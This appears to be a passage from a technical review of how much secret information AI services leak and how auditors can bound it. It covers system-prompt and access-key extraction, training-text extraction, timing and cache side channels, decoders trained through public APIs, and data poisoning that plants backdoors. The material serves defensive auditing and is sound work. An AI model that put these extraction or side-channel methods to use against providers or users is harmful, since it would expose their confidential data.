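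Embedded evaluators could inspect those systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to accept such outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. How much the public gains will depend on whether these evaluators can read raw reasoning traces, examine the service that customers use, and publish findings that the company dislikes.

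### Does full openness create trust?

Publishing everything about a model may not make auditors' special access unnecessary. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) examines fully transparent models, whose developers publish the weights, the training data, and the code and methods used for training. It concludes that users of such a model still have to trust its developer to a significant degree.

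They base their argument on a comparison with open-source software. A programmer can read source code, build the program and check that it matches the distributed version. Someone who downloads a model can check that the weights file is the one the developer published, so the travel company can rule out substitution if it runs the model itself. But the company can't easily confirm that those weights came from the published data. Current methods for training the largest models give different weights each time, even with the same data and code, and very few organisations could afford to repeat the training.

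Proof that the weights came from the data wouldn't show that the model is safe. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and training sets are too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly. Even if someone found such documents, the developer could say another party had put them on the web. Training inside trusted hardware could one day prove where the weights came from, but so far researchers have managed this only for small models and for fine-tuning.

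Full openness also helps attackers. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety training and use the weights to design better attacks. When researchers find a weakness, the developer has no simple, reliable way to patch it, and can't impose an output filter on copies that other people run. Publishing the training data exposes the developer to lawsuits over copyright and personal information, which may discourage it from using the best data.

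These are good reasons to reject the claim that openness guarantees trust, but they don't show that openness contributes nothing to it. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that users of a transparent model can run every check available for a closed one, and can also search the training data for benchmark questions, study the model's internal calculations and repeat parts of the training. A dishonest developer therefore has more to conceal. The researchers accept that a higher risk of detection might deter dishonesty, but warn that it could also create a false sense of security.

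The case against full openness is stronger on security than on trust, because what attackers gain from the weights is well established, whereas what users gain depends on how many of them carry out the extra checks. Zingg and colleagues advise judging weights, data and training methods separately rather than recommending a single level of openness. They suggest that a model with open weights and methods but closed data might suit some users best.

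## Which measure of leakage suits which risk?

No single measure suits every secret. A provider protecting an access key needs a limit on the chance that an attacker guesses it, which the average number of bits leaked doesn't provide. For training text, the right measure depends on whether the danger is a breach of privacy or the copying of protected text. No measure yet gives providers a usable guarantee for long system prompts or for a model's skill.

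### When the average number of bits misleads

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives an example in which mutual information ranks two leaks in the wrong order. The secret is a random 80-bit key. Service A prints the whole key if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise gives a stock reply. Service B always prints the key's last 11 bits.

One key in eight is a multiple of eight, so service A reveals all 80 bits an eighth of the time. The stock reply reveals only that the key is not a multiple of eight, which is worth 0.19 bits. The average leak is

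⅛ × 80 + ⅞ × 0.19 = 10.2 bits

Service B leaks 11 bits, so A is slightly safer as measured by mutual information. But if 8,000 customers each have a random key, A reveals about 1,000 of the keys. B leaves 69 bits of every key unknown, so a guess has about a 1 in 6 × 10²⁰ chance of being right.

Smith proposes measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. The min-entropy leakage is

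log₂(chance of a correct guess after the reply / chance before it)

Before any reply, the chance is 2⁻⁸⁰ for both services. After the reply, the average chance is about ⅛, or 2⁻³, for service A and 2⁻⁶⁹ for service B. The leakage is therefore 77 bits for A and 11 bits for B.

The ranking reverses because mutual information averages logarithms, while min-entropy leakage averages the chances first and then takes the logarithm. The seven customers in eight who lose almost nothing pull the average of logarithms down to 10 bits, but the one who loses everything dominates the average of chances.

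The bound for long secrets has the same weakness, because it uses average bits. For a single reply, it shows only that the attacker must be wrong at least 86% of the time with service A and 85% with service B. The true figures are 87.5% and almost 100%. The bound can rule out an attacker who nearly always succeeds, but it can't distinguish a service that loses one key in eight from one that loses almost none.

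Min-entropy leakage misses some differences in risk too. A service that always reveals all but the last three bits of the key also leaks 77 bits. An attacker with eight guesses is certain to get that key, but more guesses hardly help against service A. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, service A may be worse, because its attackers know when they hold the right key.

### Maximal leakage covers every question about the secret

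Min-entropy leakage also depends on what the attacker already believes. Suppose a customer is 90% sure that the travel company forbids late refunds, and the assistant's tone agrees with the true rule 60% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is zero for up to five replies, because they can't change the customer's best guess. Six replies that all lean towards "allowed" would change it, so the leakage from six replies is above zero. A provider that measured the leakage from one reply and multiplied it by the number of replies would wrongly conclude that no number of replies leaks anything.

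Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a stricter measure. Maximal leakage is the largest factor by which a reply can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret, such as one line of a prompt, expressed in bits. They prove that it equals

log₂ Σ_z max_t p(z|t)

For each possible reply z, the provider finds the highest probability that any secret t gives that reply, then adds up these probabilities. For the 60% assistant, each of the two tones has a probability of at most 0.6, so the sum is 1.2 and the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.2 = 0.263 bits, nine times the mutual information. To calculate this, the provider needs to know which secrets are possible but not how likely the attacker thinks each one is.

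A maximal leakage of 3 bits means that a reply multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most eight. This holds even if the attacker chooses what to guess after reading the reply. It also holds for several guesses, compared with the same number of guesses made without the reply. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) instead measures how far a reply reduces the number of guesses needed, which may suit passwords that an attacker can keep trying to guess.

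Maximal leakage also bounds the total leaked over several queries. If no query can leak more than a given amount, whatever the earlier replies were, N queries leak at most N times that amount, even in an adaptive attack. In the voucher example, the question about northern codes has a mutual information of only 3.31 bits when asked first, but its maximal leakage is log₂ 1,025, or just over 10 bits, because it has 1,025 possible replies. Adding the 2 bits for the region gives a total that covers the 12 bits two queries recover.

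A provider can turn this into a query limit. If each query leaks at most 1 bit, 60 queries raise the chance of guessing an 80-bit key to at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Unlike a limit on average bits, this limit accounts for lucky attackers.

For a yes/no secret, the same sum greatly overstates the risk. With the 60% assistant, the bound means the attacker could be certain after four replies, but a majority vote needs 235 replies to bring the error below one in a thousand. A provider should instead calculate the attacker's error directly from the probabilities of the replies.

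Maximal leakage can also understate the risk of rare but serious disclosures, because it averages over replies. If an assistant states the refund rule in 1% of its replies and otherwise gives a stock answer, its maximal leakage is log₂ 1.01, or 0.014 bits, yet one customer in a hundred learns the rule for certain. Pointwise maximal leakage, a variant listed in *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (Makur and Singh, 2025), scores each reply separately and gives the revealing reply a full bit.

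The practical obstacle is measuring the leakage. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples required grows roughly as the number of possible replies divided by the probability of the rarest secret. Sampling is therefore infeasible for free text, which has too many possible replies. A provider with a short list of possible secrets can do better by calculating each reply's probability under every secret on the list.

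### Differential privacy limits what one record can change

Differential privacy is a promise about individual records in a collection, such as one person's emails in a set of training data. It requires that, for every possible output,

p(output | data with the record) ≤ e^B × p(output | data without it)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. B is the privacy budget, which most papers write as ε. With a budget of 0.1, no output can become more than about 10.5% likelier because of one record. A common variant also allows a small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.

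Maximal leakage averages over replies, but the strict version must hold for each one. The assistant that states the refund rule 1% of the time fails the strict version for every budget, because the reply "late refunds are allowed" is impossible under the opposite rule. The same assistant would pass the variant with δ if δ were 1%, so a provider should keep δ far smaller.

Budgets add up across outputs. A hundred answers with a budget of 0.1 each have a total budget of 10, which allows one record to change the probability of a set of answers by a factor of up to about 22,000. A finer analysis reduces the total to about 5.9, or a factor of about 350, if the provider accepts a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding it.

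If the developer applies differential privacy during training, however, later queries use none of the privacy budget. The model's outputs depend on the training data only through the weights, so the guarantee holds for any number of queries, even if the developer publishes the weights. A limit on the mutual information or maximal leakage between the data and the weights would also apply to the outputs for the same reason.

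The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a passage appears in 100 records, each with a budget of 1, the passage has a budget of 100, which gives it no protection in practice.

It is also a poor fit for system prompts, because an assistant has to act on its instructions. If the travel company treated its refund rule as the protected record and set a budget of 0.1, the assistant could give the right answer under both rules at most 52.5% of the time.

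A similar problem arises when a business puts confidential examples into a prompt to show the model what to do. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) planted unique markers in such examples and wrote queries to detect them. The leakage they measured closely followed the theoretical privacy budget, which suggests that planting markers is a good way to audit leakage. The protective methods they tested often either leaked or made the model much less useful.

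### Usable information depends on the attacker's tools

By Shannon's measure, an encrypted reasoning trace can leak as much as a readable one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only what a chosen family of predictors, F, can extract. F might contain every classifier of a certain design. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor f in the family achieves:

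H_F(T|Z) = min over f in F of the average of −log₂ f(T|Z)

The usable information is H_F(T) − H_F(T|Z), where H_F(T) is the same quantity as H_F(T|Z) but for predictors that don't see the signal. If F contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with a secret, but it can increase usable information. Decryption is the clearest case. When outsiders found a way to read the encrypted reasoning of commercial models in 2026, far more of the information in the encrypted text became usable, although its Shannon information had not increased.

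Usable information is also easier to estimate. No method can certify a large amount of mutual information from a modest sample without assumptions, but an auditor who names a family of predictors has a narrower question to answer. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is not too complex and its log-losses are bounded, the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many samples halve the error.

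However, the answer holds only for the chosen family, and an attacker with a better model may extract more. The answer is also an average, so it can understate the chance of a correct guess, as the decoders' log-loss did for Grok 4's secret numbers.

For these reasons, usable information is better suited to comparing disclosure regimes than to giving guarantees. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that measures how much one signal adds to another. An auditor could use it to estimate how much information a reasoning trace gives a particular attacker beyond what the answer gives.

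### Why privacy guarantees don't measure extraction

Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy is the wrong measure when the risk is that a service prints protected text. Differential privacy makes it hard to distinguish a model trained on a record from one trained without it. Auditors often test this with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. Extraction, by contrast, succeeds whenever the service outputs the text, even if the model could have produced it without training on it.

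An existing bound shows the difference. Let p₀ be the chance of producing a text without having trained on it, and p₁ the chance after training with privacy budget B. If δ is zero, then

p₁ ≤ e^B / (e^B − 1 + 1/p₀)

With a budget of 1, the guarantee protects a random key well, because a chance of one in a trillion can rise to at most 2.7 in a trillion. It hardly restricts a stock legal notice that the model would already produce half the time, since that chance could rise to 73%.

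A text can also be easy to identify as training data but hard to extract. If training raises the probability of a passage from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹², a membership test may detect the thousandfold rise, but an attacker would still need a trillion attempts on average to obtain the passage.

The paper's formal proof is weaker than these examples because it compares upper limits on the two risks, and a higher limit doesn't show that the risk itself is higher. But the conclusion holds without the proof. For example, a model that has never trained on a company's emails satisfies the strictest possible privacy guarantee for them, but may still write the company's standard confidentiality notice word for word.

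The right measure of leakage depends on why the text needs protection. A notice that anyone could have guessed reveals nothing about the person who sent it, so differential privacy rightly doesn't count it as leakage. A publisher whose novel appears in the output has a complaint whether or not anyone could have guessed the text, and needs a measure of extraction.

### Counting the attempts that extraction takes

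The measure that Liu and colleagues propose is called (l,b)-inextractability. A service meets it if an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts on average to make it output any protected run of l tokens. If p is the chance that one attempt produces the most easily extracted run, then

b = −log₂ p

This is min-entropy again, applied to what the service outputs instead of what the attacker knows.

To estimate p, an auditor feeds in the protected text and notes how the model ranks each correct next token. A token ranked third can't have a probability above one third, because two others are at least as likely. Changing the decoding temperature or limiting the choice to the top few tokens doesn't alter the order, so the limit holds under those settings too. Multiplying the limits for each token gives an upper limit on the probability of the whole passage. If 45 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first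 and five rank second, that limit is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, and b is 5.

Several assumptions weaken this estimate as a guarantee. Users who can adjust the scores of individual tokens can change the ranking. For tokens that the service doesn't display as candidates, the estimate uses the model's ordinary probability, which a higher decoding temperature could increase.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker's prompt is the original text leading up to the passage. Liu and colleagues found that optimised prompts barely did better on 200 passages, despite taking hundreds of times more queries. However, they tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. No service could meet the definition for every prompt, because anyone who has the passage can paste it in and ask the model to repeat it.

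An attacker needs about 4.6 × 2^b attempts to be 99% sure of success when b is large. An attacker who would accept any protected passage needs far fewer, since a million passages can reduce b by about 20. If each passage takes 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts to get, then getting any one of them could take about 4,300.

### What the extraction experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested only open models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on emails from Enron and used Llama 3.1 8B to study web text and books from pre-training.

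They first compared their estimate with an older method on about 900,000 overlapping 50-token passages of web text. The older method sampled from the 40 likeliest tokens and found only about 1.5% of passages extractable, even with 100,000 attempts each. It could never produce a passage containing a token ranked below fortieth. An audit with one fixed decoding setting can therefore miss text that another setting would release.

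For many ten-token passages, a baseline model other than the target needed about a thousand attempts to guess the text from its context. Access to the target model reduced that number to nearly one.

Membership tests predicted extraction better when they used the model's raw confidence in a text than when they corrected for how predictable the text was, although the correction makes them better at detecting membership. Raw confidence is close to the extraction probability itself, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the two risks go together.

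Emails were especially easy to extract if they were repetitive, like form letters, or highly distinctive, with few plausible continuations. Liu and colleagues warn that removing near-duplicates from training data could backfire by making the remaining text more distinctive. They infer this from correlations and did not test it by removing duplicates.

They then tested defences on passages from books, counting a passage as extractable if it took at most 2³² attempts. They found that 20% of passages were extractable from the original Llama model. The share fell to 0.4% for a version that developers had trained to follow instructions and then to avoid repeating training text. Limiting the displayed token probabilities reduced it further, to 0.03%.

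That last reduction comes from the estimate's assumption that an attacker has the best decoding settings only for tokens whose probabilities the service displays. An attacker who can still change the settings might find good ones by trial and error, even without seeing the probabilities.

Differential privacy reduced extraction from the fine-tuned GPT-2, but tightening the budget did not cut extraction by several orders of magnitude, and it helped least with ten-token passages. The model can probably guess many short passages without having trained on them, and no privacy budget prevents that. The experiments included no commercial services or models above 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are not estimates for current products.

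### Matching measures to targets

Long system prompts are a difficult case because an attacker can benefit from recovering only part of one. Maximal leakage limits any score for partial success, but the limit soon becomes useless as leakage grows. If an attacker could score 0.2 out of 1 by writing a typical prompt without seeing any replies, a leak of 2.3 bits raises the limit to a perfect score. Free-text replies can carry far more than that, and sampling cannot rule out such a leak.

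These measures don't fit a model's skill, because a rival who trains on the output has no fixed secret to guess. The best available evidence of how much skill leaks is how much a student model improves when trained on that output. This shows what one rival could gain, but another might gain more by choosing better questions or starting from a stronger model.

| Target | Most suitable measure | What it can guarantee |
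|---|---|---|
| Yes/no fact, such as the refund rule | The attacker's error after N replies, calculated from the reply probabilities under each answer | A sound query limit, if the provider can calculate these probabilities for every question it allows |
| Credential, such as an access key | Maximal leakage; min-entropy leakage gives the same figure if all keys are equally likely | A limit on the chance of a correct guess, if the service has few possible replies; nothing usable yet for free text |
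| Long system prompt | Maximal leakage in theory, planted markers in practice | No usable guarantee yet; markers can reveal a leak but can't rule one out |
| Training text that is private and hard to guess | Differential privacy during training | Protection against any number of queries, but weak if many records contain the text |
| Training text that is protected but guessable, such as a famous novel | Number of attempts needed for extraction | An estimate for prompts that continue the original text, not for all prompts |
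| Model skill | Improvement of a student trained on the output | No usable guarantee yet |

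## How could an auditor set a limit on disclosure?

An auditor who knows the most that one query can leak can easily calculate a query limit, but that maximum is hard to find. For a model that writes free text with the secret in its prompt, no known method gives a maximum low enough to be useful, so an auditor will often have to ask the provider to change the design instead.

The audit has eight steps:

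1. Name the target and define success. "The system prompt" is too vague, because an attacker may need all of it or only the line about refunds.
2. Write down what the attacker already knows, and above all the chance of a correct guess without any replies.
3. List every signal the service sends, including those nobody intended.
4. For each disclosure regime, find an upper limit, C, on the bits one query can reveal, whatever the attacker has already learned.
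5. Agree with the secret's owner on the chance of a successful attack to tolerate.
6. Work out how many bits this allows in total, and divide by C to get the permitted number of queries.
7. Attack the service within that limit, using the strongest known methods.
8. Repeat the audit after each change to the model or the interface.

The list in step 3 is longer than it looks. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), APIs such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's return the length of the hidden reasoning, the reason a reply ended, the number of tokens found in a cache, a fingerprint of the system that answered, and error messages.

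Most audits will fail at step 4. For free text, counting the possible replies gives a limit too high to be useful, and a critic network's estimate may be far below the true leak.

### A budget for a 300-bit secret

Suppose the travel company's hidden prompt contains an access key of 64 random lowercase letters, which holds about 300 bits. The company will accept a 5% chance that an attacker recovers the whole key. By Fano's inequality, the attacker's chance of success is at most (bits leaked + 1)/300, so the total leakage must not exceed

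0.05 × 300 − 1 = 14 bits

The auditor can permit up to 28 queries if C is 0.5 bits, or 280 if C is 0.05 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that reasoning or logits add about 0.5 bits to the leakage per query. Their estimate is not an upper limit, so it is only an illustration here.

A provider that applied this limit to 1,000 companies, each with its own key, would have to accept up to 50 stolen keys on average. If the accepted chance of theft is 1%, the formula allows only 2 bits, and at 0.1% it allows none. For such small probabilities, an auditor should limit maximal leakage instead, which would allow 290 bits in total at 0.1%. The two budgets aren't interchangeable, because a reply can leak far more bits measured by maximal leakage than by mutual information.

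The formula also assumes that all keys are equally likely. For a secret that an attacker might guess, let q be the chance of success without any replies and s the chance that the company tolerates. The total leakage must then not exceed

s·log₂(s/q) + (1−s)·log₂((1−s)/(1−q))

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for secrets whose values are all equally likely. The rule also works for other secrets if q is the chance that the attacker's best guess is right.

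Entropy is not a safe substitute for q. Suppose a company uses a well-known template as its hidden prompt half the time and 600 random bits otherwise. The entropy is 301 bits, which suggests a budget of about 14 bits, but an attacker can guess the template and be right half the time without sending a query.

The value of q also rises if partial recovery counts as success, as it did in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments. If an attacker needs only 52 of the key's 64 letters (about 80%) in the right places, q rises from 2⁻³⁰⁰ to about 2⁻²⁰³. The budget would be even smaller for a real system prompt, because an attacker can guess much of its wording.

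The table compares budgets at a 5% tolerance.

| What the attacker needs | Bits allowed, simple formula | Bits allowed, exact formula | Queries at 0.05 bits each, exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 letters | 14 | 14.7 | 294 |
| Any 52 of the 64 letters | 9.2 | 9.9 | 197 |
| A random six-digit code | 0 | 0.71 | 14 |
| A secret that the best guess gets right 2% of the time | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

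If both answers to a yes/no question are equally likely, as with the refund rule, no disclosure budget can meet a 5% tolerance for correct guesses, because a coin toss is already right half the time.

### Accounts that pool their replies

If one attacker controls 100 accounts and each may send 28 queries at 0.5 bits, total leakage can reach 1,400 bits. The key holds only 300 bits, so the limit doesn't guarantee that any of it stays secret. To keep the total at 14 bits, each account may leak only 0.14 bits. That allows each account two queries at 0.05 bits each, or none at 0.5 bits.

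All accounts therefore share one budget for each secret. Every customer of the travel company talks to an assistant with the same hidden prompt, so honest customers' queries also count against the budget unless the provider can rule out that customers are working together. The distillation campaigns against Claude used about 24,000 accounts. To allow that many accounts two queries each, the provider would have to keep the leak below 0.0003 bits per query.

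The company can replace an access key when the key's disclosure budget runs out, but each new key brings another 5% risk. After ten keys, the chance that an attacker has obtained at least one is up to 40% if the risks are independent. Replacing a system prompt helps less, because the company usually wants the same rules in the new one.

### Fresh noise and linked queries

Even one account's queries can together disclose more than a limit allows if the auditor tests each query separately. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies small firms that disguise their prices and costs before asking a cloud model for advice. The attacker is the model's provider, which knows how the disguise works, has price statistics for the sector and can link all of a firm's queries. Real costs are confidential, so the researchers invented firms with known figures. They counted a profit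 margin as recovered if the attacker's estimate was within five percentage points of the true margin.

Three of the four disguises looked safe when tested on single prompts, because the share of margins the main attacker recovered was at most 4.4 percentage points higher than it could get by guessing from the sector statistics. When each firm asked 16 questions about the same figures, with a fresh secret for each question, the share recovered rose from 25.0% to 59.4% against a disguise that replaces numbers with others in the same order.

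Reusing the secret prevented most of this growth. To compare the two policies fairly, Li and colleagues used an attacker that considers all the numbers in a prompt together. Over 16 queries, its success rate rose from 23.9% to 53.9% with fresh secrets, but only to 24.4% with a reused one.

Suppose a firm disguises a price by multiplying it by a secret factor between 0.1 and 10, chosen at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale. From one disguised price, the provider can only narrow the true price to a hundredfold range. If the firm sends the same price again with a new factor each time, the provider can rule out more of that range, and after 16 queries the highest possible price is typically only 1.7 times the lowest. The provider would learn nothing more from the later queries if the firm reused the first factor.

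Reuse can reveal the margin in a single query, because multiplying both price and cost by the same factor leaves the margin unchanged. A more exact attacker also gained 5.6 percentage points against reused secrets, with a confidence interval that reached 14. The rates for real firms could differ from those for invented ones, but the auditor should still test the longest history that an attacker could collect.

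### Signals nobody meant to send

An eavesdropper on an encrypted stream can use the timing of its pieces as well as their size. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports 67.4% accuracy in using these two signals to identify which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, compared with 16.7% for guessing. If the six kinds are equally common, Fano's inequality implies a leak of at least 0.9 bits per reply. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses the same signals to infer a prompt's topic, even when a provider sends several tokens at once. Padding that evens out the sizes, such as OpenAI's, doesn't hide the timing.

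A service can also leak information through messages that its users never see. Yuan and colleagues tested a set-up in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document and drafts text for a larger cloud model to check. They hid a six-digit code in the document. In 5 of the 48 sessions that asked for the code, the device sent the whole code to the cloud in drafts that the cloud model rejected, although no final answer contained it.

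Some services choose between a stronger and a weaker model for each request. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) shows that a record of these choices can reveal which users often ask medical questions. One defence kept each user's count of requests to the stronger model within a narrow band. After 20 requests, 60.5% of users who often asked medical questions were at the bottom of the band, compared with 34.4% of those who had asked none, so the limit itself leaked information, as a refusal can.

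### Leakage bounded by design

Providers often store the results of processing a prompt so that another prompt with the same opening gets a faster reply. If customers share this cache, an attacker can send a guess at the next words of someone else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests the guess was right.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence that limits how much these response times can reveal. It counts the different continuations a logged-in user tries after a sensitive opening. By default, the first continuation gets a reply at normal speed. The defence holds back replies to later ones until about 97% of wrong guesses would have received a reply, so that right and wrong guesses take equally long. It delays the whole stream by the same amount, because a burst of tokens after a pause would reveal the delay.

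The proof uses δ, the total variation distance between the distributions of reply times for right and wrong guesses. This is the most that the probability of any set of times can differ between the two cases. With probability 1 − δ, a reply time can be treated as drawn from a distribution that is the same for right and wrong guesses, so it reveals nothing. With probability δ, it reveals at most whether the guess was right, which is at most 1 bit. A delayed reply therefore leaks at most δ bits, whatever the attacker already believes, which is the kind of limit that step 4 requires.

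If N₁ guesses get normal replies that leak at most 1 bit each, k guesses leak at most

N₁ + (k − N₁)·δ

With one normal reply and a δ of 0.06, a budget of 14 bits allows 217 guesses instead of 14. But a normal reply can leak more than 1 bit, because its timing may also reveal how much of a long guess was right. If it leaks 10 bits, the budget allows 67 guesses.

The design determines the form of this bound, but δ still has to be measured. Yan and Zhang derived 0.06 from an attack with an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In another of their tests, an attack based on the gaps between tokens reached an AUC of 0.63 on one model. By the same conversion, δ would be 0.26, and the budget would last only 51 guesses. The conversion is rough because it treats AUC as accuracy, and a better attack might yield a larger δ. Their theoretical upper limit on δ also includes terms for estimation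 errors and slow replies, which a provider would have to measure.

In practice the defence worked well against known attacks. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut the success rate of one attack from 92.4% to 0.2%. On a smaller Llama model, an honest user's first request still took about 150 milliseconds, while replies during an attack took 418 milliseconds.

Attackers can still pool accounts. Anonymous users share one count, but each logged-in user has a separate one so that doctors who read the same patient's record don't slow each other down. An attacker with 100 logged-in accounts therefore gets 100 normal replies, which could leak 100 bits or more. The counts also fade with time, because Yan and Zhang expect the cached text to expire before a patient attacker can finish. But a busy assistant's hidden prompt might stay in the cache all day, since every new customer renews it.

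Their rule for allowing more normal replies is also unsafe. It multiplies the acceptable chance that an attacker succeeds by the number of equally likely secrets, so at 5% it allows 50,000 guesses at a six-digit code. That limit would be right if each guess tested only the whole code, but an attacker who can tell from the timing whether each digit matches needs at most 54 guesses.

The system by Yuan and colleagues comes closer to enforcing a budget by design. The cloud model receives only the user's question and proposes tokens with their probabilities. The user's device reads the private document and makes the final choice of each token. A ledger on the device records how far the document shifts each token's probabilities from the cloud's proposal, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the total reaches the budget, the device stops using the document. Because the device has both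 sets of probabilities, it can calculate the divergence instead of estimating it from samples. The total accumulates across answers, so the device has to keep one ledger per document. The ledger doesn't account for information disclosed through timing.

This guarantee greatly reduces usefulness. The table shows results on 300 mathematics problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model running on the device.

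| Method | Average charge | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone | None | 1.2% |
| Ledger with a budget of 23 bits | 23 bits | 1.2% |
| Ledger without a limit | 104 bits | 76.9% |
| Cloud writes a program, device runs it offline | None | 69.1% |
| User uploads the whole problem | No ledger | 87.0% |

In a separate run, a budget of 92 bits raised accuracy to only 49%. The program was more accurate, and it revealed none of the numbers because the cloud model wrote it with blanks that the device filled in.

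The travel company could use the same idea to protect its access key. If a separate program holds the key and makes the bookings, the model never sees the key, so it can't reveal it, however many queries an attacker sends. The refund rule is harder to hide this way, because customers can work it out from which refunds the program grants.

### Testing the limit

An auditor can check a limit by planting random secrets and trying to recover them within the permitted number of queries, but a few failed attacks prove little. Yuan and colleagues searched the messages their protected system sent to the cloud, excluding the answers themselves, and found no planted codes in 48 sessions. At 95% confidence, codes could still appear in up to 6.1% of sessions. To show at the same confidence level that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, an auditor needs 59 complete attempts without a success,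 and the result applies only to that attack.

The auditor must also assume that attackers train their decoders elsewhere. Fairoze and colleagues trained theirs through the public API of the same model, so the company whose secrets were at risk would never have seen the training queries, and a query limit on the travel company's assistant would not count them. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the training cost at most $7.26, and the decoder stopped improving after roughly 2,000 to 4,000 queries. One decoder then works against every user of that model.

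Results for one model don't carry over to another. Some models in the same study never leaked two-digit secrets at a rate above chance, however much the researchers spent. A model can also change without notice. In May 2026, xAI retired the identifiers for Grok 4 and silently redirected requests that still used them, so an audit of Grok 4 no longer applied to the model answering those requests.

Bits leaked by an old model still count toward the limit after a new model replaces it. If the old model leaked 10 of the permitted 14 bits about a key that is still in use, the new one may leak only 4.

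### Can tighter limits pay for richer signals?

MBZUAI suggests that a provider can compensate for returning richer signals by limiting query rates and making decoding less random. In the 300-bit example, raising the leak from 0.05 to 0.5 bits per query would require cutting the limit from 280 queries to 28. This works if both leakage figures are true upper bounds and the provider can count all of an attacker's queries. A provider might be able to count them for a small group of vetted researchers, but not for a public service where attackers can open more accounts.

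Rate limits are also the wrong kind of limit for a fixed secret, which needs a cap on the total number of queries over its lifetime. MBZUAI describes the budget in queries per hour, but at 28 queries an hour and 0.5 bits per query, an attacker could collect 336 bits in a day, more than the whole key. A rate limit also can't protect against a signal that reveals the whole secret at once, as a single token probability can do for the refund rule.

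Less random decoding is an even weaker way to compensate, because it can increase a leak as well as reduce it. Kaneko and Baldwin describe the least random settings they tested as outside typical production ranges, so providers may be unwilling to use them. Lowering the decoding temperature also doesn't change the token probabilities a service returns if it calculated them before applying the temperature.

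Rate limits make attacks slower and more expensive, but a provider that offers token probabilities or full reasoning will usually get more protection from restricting who receives them than from lowering everyone's query limit.

### Does anyone use a budget in bits?

A search of research preprints found proposals to limit disclosure by a budget in bits, but no provider, standard or regulator that uses one. The search didn't cover standards, regulations or providers' own documents, so such a budget may already be in use. The provider policies described earlier restrict the kinds of signal a customer can receive but don't state how much each may reveal.

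Yuan and colleagues' ledger is the closest thing to a working example, but they tested it only on open models. It requires token probabilities, a server-side cache, and the ability to continue from text the user supplies. Hosted APIs currently offer only some of these.
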